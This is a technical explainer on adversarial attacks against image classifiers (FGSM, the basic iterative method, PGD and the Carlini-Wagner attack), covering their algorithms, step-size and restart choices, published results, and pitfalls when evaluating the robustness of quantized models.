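Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the attack on a linear classifier, for which it is exact. The classifier separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a limit of 0.25. They then attacked classifiers for all ten MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10. The softmax classifier in the table is linear up to its final softmax. Maxout networks are deep networks whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

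| Model | Data | Limit | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, preprocessed scale | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A limit of 0.25 lets each pixel change by a quarter of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this limit on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. On photographs, a change of that size would be obvious.

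The CIFAR-10 limit of 0.1 applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it amounts to about a fifth of a standard deviation. It is therefore not comparable with limits on 0-to-1 pixels.

The best-known example from the same work is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels as a gibbon after the attack. The limit was 0.007 on the network's own input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image, or 1/255 (about 0.004) on a scale from 0 to 1. This example shows how small a successful change can be, but not how often the attack works. Kurakin and colleagues report that an undefended network mislabelled 63% to 69% of attacked ImageNet images for limits between 2 and 32 pixel levels out of 255, so it still labelled about a third of them correctly.

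### The linear explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas early explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Their argument starts from a weighted sum like the margin above. If the n weights have average size m, changing every pixel value by ε can shift the sum by εmn. In the four-pixel example, m is 1.5 and n is 4, which gives the 6ε found earlier. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel value changes by more than ε, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum much less because its effects mostly cancel.

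Designers of deep networks choose units such as ReLU and maxout partly because these units behave almost linearly, which makes the networks easier to train. If the networks are close to linear, an attack derived from a linear approximation should fool them, and it did. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's logits for one digit as ε varied, and found that the logits followed nearly straight segments. A radial basis function network, which is less linear, still misclassified 55.4% of attacked MNIST digits, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%.

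Later work supports part of this. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) used an L2 version of the attack and found that a linear approximation accurately predicts how the logits respond to small changes. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step of this kind finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights are not random.

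*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) provides the most direct test of the assumption that the network is linear around the image. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and the paper presents a method for finding every point where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this method to the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear around the image. It also typically crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one comparison.

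Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line, because crossing many pieces would not matter if they all had similar slopes. The average difference was more than 250%. They conclude that the linear approximation is poor in this region and that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

This is strong evidence against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, but the 250% figure doesn't show whether the gradient changed direction, which matters more. A gradient that became 3.5 times as long without turning would also differ from the original by 250%, and FGSM would be unaffected because it uses only signs. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared the changes made by one-step and multi-step attacks on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, and found an average cosine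 of 0.13 between them. The changes pointed in quite different directions, although the one-step attack still caused errors on 69.6% of images.

Networks trained to resist attacks tend to be more linear than ordinary ones, which also counts against the linear explanation. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the attack-resistant networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines in input space. If too much linearity were the main cause of adversarial examples, these networks should be less linear. The argument that many small changes add up probably still explains why a crude attack works at all, but it doesn't follow that one step finds the worst change, or even a good one.

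### What success and failure mean

A successful FGSM attack proves that the model misclassifies some version of that image within the perturbation limit, even if the gradient was inaccurate. The tester can confirm this by running the model on the attacked image and measuring the change. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy at that limit.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, partly because the step can overshoot, passing through a region where the model is wrong and landing where it is right again. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the targeted version on an undefended ImageNet network, accuracy was 30.8% at a limit of 2 pixel levels, 27.2% at 4 and at 8, and 29.5% at 16. A larger limit includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the rise at 16 must come from the attack. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow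 and Bengio, 2016) reports that accuracy under untargeted FGSM stayed roughly level up to a limit of 32 and then fell towards zero at 128, by which point people could not recognize the pictures either.

Overshoot can be more severe in networks trained on FGSM images as a defence. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested one such network at many step sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255, so a tester who tried only the larger step would have missed the weakness. Testers can avoid this by computing the gradient once, trying several step sizes up to the limit, and counting the attack as successful if any of them works. Each extra step size requires only one forward pass.

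The other reason is that the gradient at the image may point in a poor direction. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by taking a small random step before computing the gradient, while keeping the total change within the same limit. This raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0% on the standard Inception v3, and from 26.6% to 64.8% on a version trained to resist one-step attacks. Most of the second network's apparent robustness came from sharp curvature close to the image, which gave the original attack a poor direction.

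Training against FGSM can produce a network that resists FGSM and almost nothing else. In one run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% while accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 at the same time. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports the same collapse within a single pass through the training data. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network continued to resist FGSM throughout.

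Networks trained on FGSM examples can also learn to infer the true label from the perturbation. FGSM uses that label to compute its step, which produces a pattern regular enough for a network to learn. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. Their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and between 86% and 89% of attacked ones. They recommend computing the gradient with the model's predicted label instead of the true one.

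Most quantized classifiers haven't been trained against attacks, so these extreme cases may not arise. But a fully quantized model's input gradient can also give poor attack directions, because it comes from the straight-through estimator. A 2-bit model may score higher than its 32-bit original under FGSM because it is harder to fool or because its gradient is a worse guide, and the score alone doesn't show which. Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation, and note that its inventors meant it to demonstrate linearity, not to measure robustness.

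## The basic iterative method, a repeated-step attack

The fast gradient sign method can fail because it relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide to other points within the perturbation limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps instead of one large one and recomputes the gradient before each. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin et al., 2016) introduced the method.

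### The algorithm

The attack needs an image x with true label y, a perturbation limit ε, a step size α and a number of steps T.

1. Start at the original image: x_0 = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss J(x_k, y) with respect to the pixel values of the current image x_k.
3. Add α to every pixel value with a positive slope and subtract α from every one with a negative slope.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original image and inside the valid pixel range.
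5. Go back to line 2, until the attack has taken T steps.

Lines 2 to 4 amount to

x_(k+1) = clip_(x,ε)(x_k + α·sign(gradient of J(x_k, y)))

Line 4 always clips relative to the original image, so no pixel changes by more than ε, however many steps the attack takes. With a limit of 0.03, a pixel value of 0.50 can move between 0.47 and 0.53, and one of 0.99 between 0.96 and 1. A single step with α = ε is FGSM. T steps require T forward and backward passes.

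Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0-to-255 scale and moved each value by one level per step. They took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 at a limit of 8, 20 at 16 and 36 at 32. They chose this number heuristically, to let pixel values reach the limit with a manageable amount of computation. It leaves few spare steps. At a limit of 16, a pixel value can move the wrong way only twice and still reach the limit, because each wrong step takes another to undo. Moving by whole levels keeps pixel values at whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving the image in a lossless 8-bit format doesn't alter the attack.

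The same work includes a targeted variant. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The iterative least-likely-class method finds the class that the model considers least probable for the original image, keeps it as the target t throughout, and subtracts each step to lower the loss for that class:

x_(k+1) = clip_(x,ε)(x_k − α·sign(gradient of J(x_k, t)))

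The least likely class usually looks nothing like the true one, so targeting it produces more striking mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

### A case where one step fails

Suppose an attacker can change two pixel values by d1 and d2, each by at most 0.1, and the margin is

0.12 − 2·d1 − d2 + 4·max(0, d1 − 0.05)

The last term comes from one ReLU unit, which switches on when d1 exceeds 0.05. Increasing d1 lowers the margin at a rate of 2 up to that point and raises the margin at the same rate after that.

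At the original image, both slopes of the margin are negative, so FGSM raises both values by 0.1. The margin there is 0.12 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.02, and the label is still correct. BIM with four steps of 0.025 takes a different path:

| Step | d1 | d2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.075 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

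The third step overshoots because the ReLU unit is still off at exactly 0.05. The next gradient has the opposite sign for d1, so the attack moves d1 back while still raising d2. The attack ends at the lowest margin within the limit.

A single step of 0.05 would also have fooled this classifier, with a margin of −0.03. But if the constant were 0.16 instead of 0.12, the best single step of any size would leave a margin of 0.01, while BIM would reach −0.04. FGSM has to move both values by the same amount, and fooling the classifier with the larger constant would require moving them by different amounts.

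A fifth step would take d1 back to 0.075, and the attack would then alternate between the two points. With the constant at 0.16, the margin would alternate between −0.04 and 0.01, so the attack would succeed after four steps and fail after five. The standard implementations in three popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) don't check for success along the way, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. It's better to classify the image after every step and stop at the first misclassification, which also saves time.

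### The comparison on Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class method against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with limits of 2 to 128 levels on the change to each pixel. Even at the smallest limits, FGSM roughly halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the most probable label is correct. It cut top-5 accuracy, which only requires the true label to be among the five most probable, by about 40%.

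BIM did better than FGSM at perturbation limits below 48 and then stopped improving. Part of the reason may be that, at any limit above 16, BIM takes only four more steps than it needs to reach the limit. BIM also makes finer changes than FGSM, so the picture stays recognizable at larger limits.

The least-likely-class method made the model mislabel most images even at fairly small limits. Targeted attacks are normally harder, but this test measured accuracy, so any wrong label counted, even if it wasn't the target. Kurakin and colleagues kept to limits of 16 or less for the rest of the study, which measured how many adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed.

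### Projected gradient descent

Most current tests use a close relative of BIM called projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that repeated FGSM is essentially a case of this standard optimization method, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest allowed point (the projection). Under an L-infinity limit, clipping each pixel value separately gives the nearest allowed point, so the projection is the same as line 4 of BIM. The method is called "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss.

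In practice, PGD and BIM differ in their starting point. Mądry and colleagues first add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and they can repeat the attack from several random starts. Doldo and colleagues, however, start their standard PGD at the original image, which makes it the same attack as BIM.

PGD has largely replaced BIM in recent work. Huckelberry and colleagues attacked 8-bit models with FGSM and PGD. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation limit, with three random starts per image, and counted the attack as successful if any start worked.

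Evidence on how much the random start matters is mixed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were far apart but had very similar losses, which suggests that one start is nearly as good as another. Even so, restarts lowered the accuracy of their MNIST network, which they had trained to resist PGD. With 40 steps, accuracy fell from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20 starts. With 100 steps, it fell from 91.8% to 89.3%.

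*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger effect on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Running 100 steps without restarts lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but adding 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure was measured on 1,000 images, so its margin of error is about 3 points.

More recent results from Doldo and colleagues show much less benefit from random restarts. They tested seven attack-trained CIFAR models with up to 500 steps per image, and restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. Their attack restarts only when it begins to repeat itself. It rarely did so on two of the models and typically took more than 400 steps to do so on a third, so those three results provide little evidence about restarts. On the other four, 500 steps allowed perhaps a dozen restarts for a typical image that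 survived the attack, far fewer than 1,000.

Restarts help less on ordinary models, because the attack nearly always succeeds without them. Durgule's normally trained network misclassified all 10,000 attacked images, and in a closer analysis it misclassified most images after the first step. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ResNet50 at a perturbation limit of 4/255. These results may not apply to fully quantized models, whose gradients are less reliable.

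Restarts also matter when comparing models, because they could change the ranking. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models with two kinds of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a picture. Three random restarts raised the attack's success rate but did not change the overall pattern of which models were more vulnerable.

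BIM and PGD are too similar to count as independent evidence. Carlini and colleagues call them nearly identical apart from the random start and recommend pairing one of them with a different kind of attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives the same advice.

### Choosing the step size

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far a pixel value can travel. Dividing this distance by the limit makes different settings comparable:

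| Source | Limit | Steps × step size | Travel ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernhard and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 100 × 0.0003 | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 levels | 20 × 1 level | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 20 × 2 levels | 5 |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 20 × 0.025 | 5 |
| Doldo and colleagues, ImageNet | 4 levels | 1,000 × 1 level | 250 |

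A ratio of 1 is the minimum for reaching the edge of the allowed region from the original image. With the settings of Bernhard and colleagues, a pixel value reaches the edge only if its gradient has the same sign at all 100 steps. Their results suggest that it often didn't. On the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the average L2 distance was 1.17 for BIM and 1.65 for FGSM. A distance of 1.17 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.021 per value, or 70% of the limit, equivalent to 85 steps in one direction and 15 in the other. BIM was still the stronger attack on this model, reducing accuracy to 7%, compared with 12% for FGSM.

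The same settings may weaken the attack more at some bit-widths than at others. On the model with 1-bit weights and activations, the average distance was only 1.01. These averages cover only successful attacks, but they suggest that the signs changed more often on this model, or that more of the slopes were zero. So part of the model's apparent resistance to BIM could come from the step size.

A random start can require more movement, because a value that starts at −ε must move 2ε to reach +ε. If the step size times the number of steps is less than 2ε, some end points can't be reached from some starts.

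*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a case where small steps made PGD weaker than FGSM. Ten-step PGD became stronger with each increase in step size from 0.005 to 0.10, but overtook FGSM only at about 0.05. The data were tables of cybersecurity measurements, not images, and the paper attributes the effect to how the data were normalized. The underlying problem is that the steps were too small to use the whole limit, which can also happen with images.

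Steps can also be too large. In the two-pixel example, a step size of 0.1 takes the attack to (0.1, 0.1), then to (0, 0.1), then back to (0.1, 0.1). The margin is 0.02 at both points, so the attack fails however many steps it takes.

A step size of a quarter of the limit is a common compromise. Doldo and colleagues chose it because it gave relatively good results, although it wasn't the best for every model. A fair comparison therefore uses the same few step sizes at every bit-width and counts an image as misclassified if the attack succeeds with any of them.

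### Adding steps and restarts

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps to check whether it has taken enough. The curve should level off, and doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect attacks with one-level steps to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million.

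The step size has to stay fixed during this check. If the attack program sets α to ε/T, doubling T halves the step, so the total distance the attack can move stays equal to the limit ε. The curve could then look flat even though the attack still can't reach most of the edge. For the settings of Bernhard and colleagues, the useful test would be 200 steps of 0.0003, not 0.00015.

A flat curve can also mean that the attack is cycling through the same images, as in the two-pixel example. BIM has no randomness, so if it returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues use this to stop early without changing the result. On one attack-trained ImageNet model, stopping at the first repeated image cut the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million. But a cycle shows only that continuing this run won't produce new images, and a different step size or starting point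 may still succeed.

Carlini and colleagues advise trying random starts at least once to see whether they change the result, and note that earlier work found at least ten starts to be effective. Ten starts of 100 steps on 10,000 images could take 10 million forward and backward passes, but far fewer if the attack skips images on which it has already succeeded. Including the original image as one of the starts makes sense because the result then covers BIM as well as PGD.

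Some attacks adjust the step size automatically. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) found that fixed-step PGD levelled off quickly while its own method, Auto-PGD, continued to improve. But on five of the seven CIFAR models that Doldo and colleagues tested, fixed steps of a quarter of the limit lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD did, by up to 11 points. This gap is surprisingly large for a change of step rule, and the way they ran the comparison may explain part of it. Auto-PGD was slightly stronger on the other two models, so neither attack is a safe substitute for the other.

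BIM should also fool the model more often than FGSM at the same limit. If it doesn't, Carlini and colleagues suspect a mistake in the attack and suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. If the loss jumps up and down, the steps are probably too large. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

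## The Carlini-Wagner attack, a search for the smallest change

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong label, so its result for each image is a distance. Unlike the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, it has no perturbation limit. Carlini and Wagner designed three versions in 2016, each for a different distance measure. Quantization studies normally use the L2 version.

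### Replacing the label condition with a penalty

Let x be the image, δ the change and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker has to find the δ with the smallest L2 length for which the model labels x + δ as t and every pixel value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Gradient descent can't handle the first condition, because a label changes abruptly and has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the model gives the label t, and add this function to the quantity to be minimized:

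minimize ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 distance, and the positive constant c sets the weight of the label relative to the distance. Christian Szegedy's group had minimized a similar sum in 2013, with the cross-entropy loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner build f from the logits Z instead:

f(x') = max(largest other logit − Z_t, −κ)

The first term is positive as long as another class has a higher logit than the target. The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how far the target's logit must exceed the highest other logit before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as the two logits are equal, and from then on only the distance matters. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change, so it is mainly useful when the image also has to fool a second model.

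Quantization studies use the untargeted form, where y is the true label:

f(x') = max(Z_y − largest other logit, −κ)

This is the margin, cut off at −κ. Carlini and Wagner did not develop the untargeted form. They regard it as faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original image. On CIFAR-10, trying every wrong class takes nine attacks per image.

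### The four-pixel example

The four-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM has weights w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and a margin of 0.7. While the margin is above −κ, the attack minimizes

‖δ‖² + c·(0.7 + 2δ_1 − δ_2 + δ_3 − 2δ_4)

Setting the slope for each pixel to zero gives δ = −(c/2)·w. The squares of the weights add up to 10, so this change lowers the margin by 5c.

| c | Margin, κ = 0 | L2 distance, κ = 0 | Margin, κ = 0.5 | L2 distance, κ = 0.5 |
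|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.079 | 0.45 | 0.079 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.158 | 0.20 | 0.158 |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.221 | 0 | 0.221 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.221 | −0.30 | 0.316 |
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.221 | −0.50 | 0.379 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.221 | −0.50 | 0.379 |

With κ = 0, the attack first reaches the boundary at c = 0.14. The change is (−0.14, 0.07, −0.07, 0.14), the smallest L2 change that brings the margin to zero. Increasing c further makes no difference, because f can't fall below zero. With κ = 0.5, the attack needs c = 0.24 to reach the full lead, and the measured distance is 0.379, which is 71% larger even though the model is no more robust.

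The effects of c and κ depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit changes no labels, but it halves the c needed at κ = 0, to 0.07, and reduces the distance at κ = 0.5 from 0.379 to 0.300. If models at different bit-widths have logits of different sizes, the same positive κ is stricter for some models than for others. A tester who wants to compare distances can avoid this problem by setting κ to zero.

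### Keeping the pixel values valid

The second condition, that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, didn't matter in this example, but it often matters for real images. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to enforce it.

One way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 is to clip the image after every step, as the basic iterative method does. This can work poorly with optimizers that use momentum, because their updates don't account for the clipping. Another way is to leave the image unclipped and clip only the copy that goes into f. A pixel value can then drift far above 1, where the slope of f with respect to that value is zero, so the gradient of f doesn't show that lowering the value would help.

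The third way, which they adopted, is a change of variables. The attack gives each pixel value an unrestricted number u and computes the pixel from it:

x' = ½(tanh(u) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x' always lies between 0 and 1, and the optimizer can change u freely without producing an invalid image. In the example, the first pixel starts at 0.6 (u = 0.203) and ends at 0.46 (u = −0.080). A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite u, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the formula very slightly. Pixels near the ends of the range also change slowly. The same small change in u moves a pixel at 0.99 only about 1/25 as far as one at 0.5.

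On MNIST, with random target classes and the best choice of f, the average distance was 3.47 with the tanh formula, 3.41 with clipping after every step and 4.11 with clipping inside f. The tanh formula was no better on this measure than clipping after every step, but both produced smaller changes than clipping inside f.

### Searching for c

For a given c, the attack minimizes the sum with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step for each variable to its recent gradients. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases, it needed no more than 1,000 iterations to come within 5% of the best value.

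An outer loop searches for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. It raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success. In the four-pixel example, suppose the attack fails at c = 0.1 and succeeds at c = 1. Repeatedly halving the interval gives 0.55, 0.325, 0.213 and 0.156, which all succeed, and then 0.128, which fails. The attack keeps the successful image closest to the original from the whole search.

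In that example, any c above 0.14 gives the same answer, but in a deep network the search for c matters. If c is large, the first steps go wherever f falls fastest, regardless of distance, and the optimizer may then settle on a distant solution. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. The smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

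The best value of c also varies greatly between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found best values from 2^−11 to 2^5 on MNIST, about a 65,000-fold range. Models trained to resist attacks often needed higher values. A tester who tunes c on the 32-bit model and reuses it at other bit-widths may weaken the attack on those models.

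Even with a good c, gradient descent can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner suggest also starting from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

### Seven choices of f

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 MNIST cases. The table gives the results with the tanh formula, for each image's easiest target class and for a random target class. Distances are averages over successful attacks, so they are comparable only between rows with the same success rate.

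| Objective | Easiest target: distance, success | Random target: distance, success |
|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy loss | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% |
| f2: difference in probability, cut off at zero | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% |
| f3: smoothed version of f2 | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% |
| f4: shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% |
| f5: logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% |
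| f6: difference in logits, cut off at zero | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% |
| f7: smoothed version of f6 | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% |

The final attack uses f6, with κ added. Its average distances on MNIST were 1.36 for the easiest target and 1.76 for a random one. Their squares are close to the f6 entries in the table, so the table may give squared distances, though that would hardly affect the ranking.

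Of the four objectives that always succeeded, cross-entropy needed the largest changes. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to how much its slope varies. As an image moves towards its adversarial version, the target's logit changes almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average slope of 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. The attack needs a c of around a million to change the image at all. Near the boundary, that value is hundreds of thousands of times too large, so the attack ignores the distance.

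The two-class loss from the four-pixel example behaves the same way. Its slope with respect to the margin m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is about one millionth at a margin of 14 and one half at the boundary. The margin itself has a slope of 1 everywhere, so a single value of c can work along the whole path.

This explanation works well for objectives based directly on probabilities, and for untargeted attacks that raise the loss of the true class. It works less well for the targeted cross-entropy in the table, because the loss for a target class is steepest when the target's probability is near zero. Rony and colleagues also mention that cross-entropy has no upper limit and so can dominate the sum, which may matter more in this case. It is also unclear exactly what Carlini and Wagner ran, because the printed formulas for f1 and f5 seem to contain mistakes. The f5 formula takes the logarithm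 of a number that is never positive.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 distance is the number of pixels that change, by any amount. It has no useful slope, so the L0 version of the attack works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack on the whole image, finds the pixel whose change contributed least to lowering f, and permanently restores that pixel to its original value. It repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. It measures a pixel's contribution by multiplying the size of the change by the slope of f. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change instead led to 1.5 times as many altered pixels. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the L0 version changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for an earlier attack that added pixels one at a time.

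For the L-infinity version, Carlini and Wagner replace the squared distance with a penalty on every pixel change above a threshold τ, equal to the amount above it. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack gets all the changes below it. If the attack penalized only the largest change, it would make little progress. With one value changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, gradient descent would reduce the first while the second grew, and then the two would swap roles.

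The L-infinity version of the attack has little advantage in a test that uses L-infinity limits. On CIFAR-10, its average distance for random targets was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for a version of the basic iterative method that searched for the smallest working limit. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under a common limit on computation. On CIFAR-10, two implementations of the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack were among the worst, and the basic iterative method was among the best.

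### How the attack broke defensive distillation

The attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and others had proposed to protect any neural network. The defender trains a first network, dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again dividing the logits by T. At test time the defender removes the division.

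Because training divides the logits by T, the second network learns to make them about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that at T = 100 the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. If a two-class model's logit for the true class is 2 higher than its logit for the other class, the other class has probability 0.12. With a difference of 200, that probability is about 10^−87, which a 32-bit number stores as zero. The slope of the loss also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. In the original tests of the defence, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the success rate of an attack that alters a few pixels from 91% to 0.5%.

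The Carlini-Wagner attack takes its slope from the logits, before softmax, so large logits don't stop it. All three versions succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. The average L2 distance for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. That may slightly understate its effect on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still under three pixel levels per value. On MNIST, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between temperature and distance (−0.05).

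In a shorter paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the earlier attack instead of replacing it. They divided the logits by T again before softmax and made two smaller changes to how the attack picks pixels. It then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an undefended network, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45. The defence had hidden the gradient without making the network harder to fool. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

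A quantized classifier can have both very large logits at the output and rounding in the hidden layers. Using logits addresses only the first problem, so the Carlini-Wagner attack still depends on the straight-through estimator when the model is fully quantized.

### What the search costs

Every iteration takes a forward and a backward pass, and every new value of c starts another run. The number of iterations allowed per image varies enormously between studies:

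| Source | Searches × iterations | Maximum per image | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 20 × 10,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Bernhard and colleagues | 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* | 20 × 25 | 500 | 5 |

The two quantization studies also began the search for c at different values, 0.9 and 0.01 respectively.

When the search is cut short, the attack usually still finds an adversarial example, but one farther from the original image. Rony and colleagues measured this effect with untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. They also tested their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which doesn't need c. DDN follows the gradient while holding the change at a set L2 length, which it shortens by 5% whenever the image fools the model and lengthens by 5% whenever it doesn't.

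| Average L2 distance | Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | DDN, 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.74 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.192 | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

With four searches of 25 iterations, the Carlini-Wagner attack found distances about 25% larger than the long search did on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and more than three times as large on ImageNet. This error can't be seen in the success rate, because every attack in the table succeeded on at least 99.4% of images. The short runs used settings tuned for each dataset, so the error could be larger without tuning.

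With the same 100 iterations, the attack found smaller distances when it used them all on one value of c than when it divided them among several. This suggests that 20 searches of 25 iterations may be a poor use of 500 iterations, because each search ends before Adam has time to reduce the distance. However, in targeted attacks on MNIST, the success rate against the hardest target class fell from 70% with four searches to 32% with one.

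Bernhard and colleagues saw the same pattern when they increased the number of iterations from 100 to 1,000. Adversarial accuracy hardly changed, but the L2 distance continued to fall. They used 100 iterations to save time because they judged that this did not affect their interpretation. That is reasonable for their accuracy figures, but their distances are probably too high.

The error probably differs between bit-widths, which would distort the comparison. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reports that the attack took longer to converge on models with few bits. With a fixed number of iterations, the attack therefore stops further from the smallest change on those models, and they appear more robust. The paper attributes the larger distances to the models' insensitivity to small changes, but an unfinished search would also produce them. Running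 the attack again with ten times as many iterations on a sample of images would help separate the two explanations. If the gap between bit-widths shrinks, the unfinished search caused part of it.

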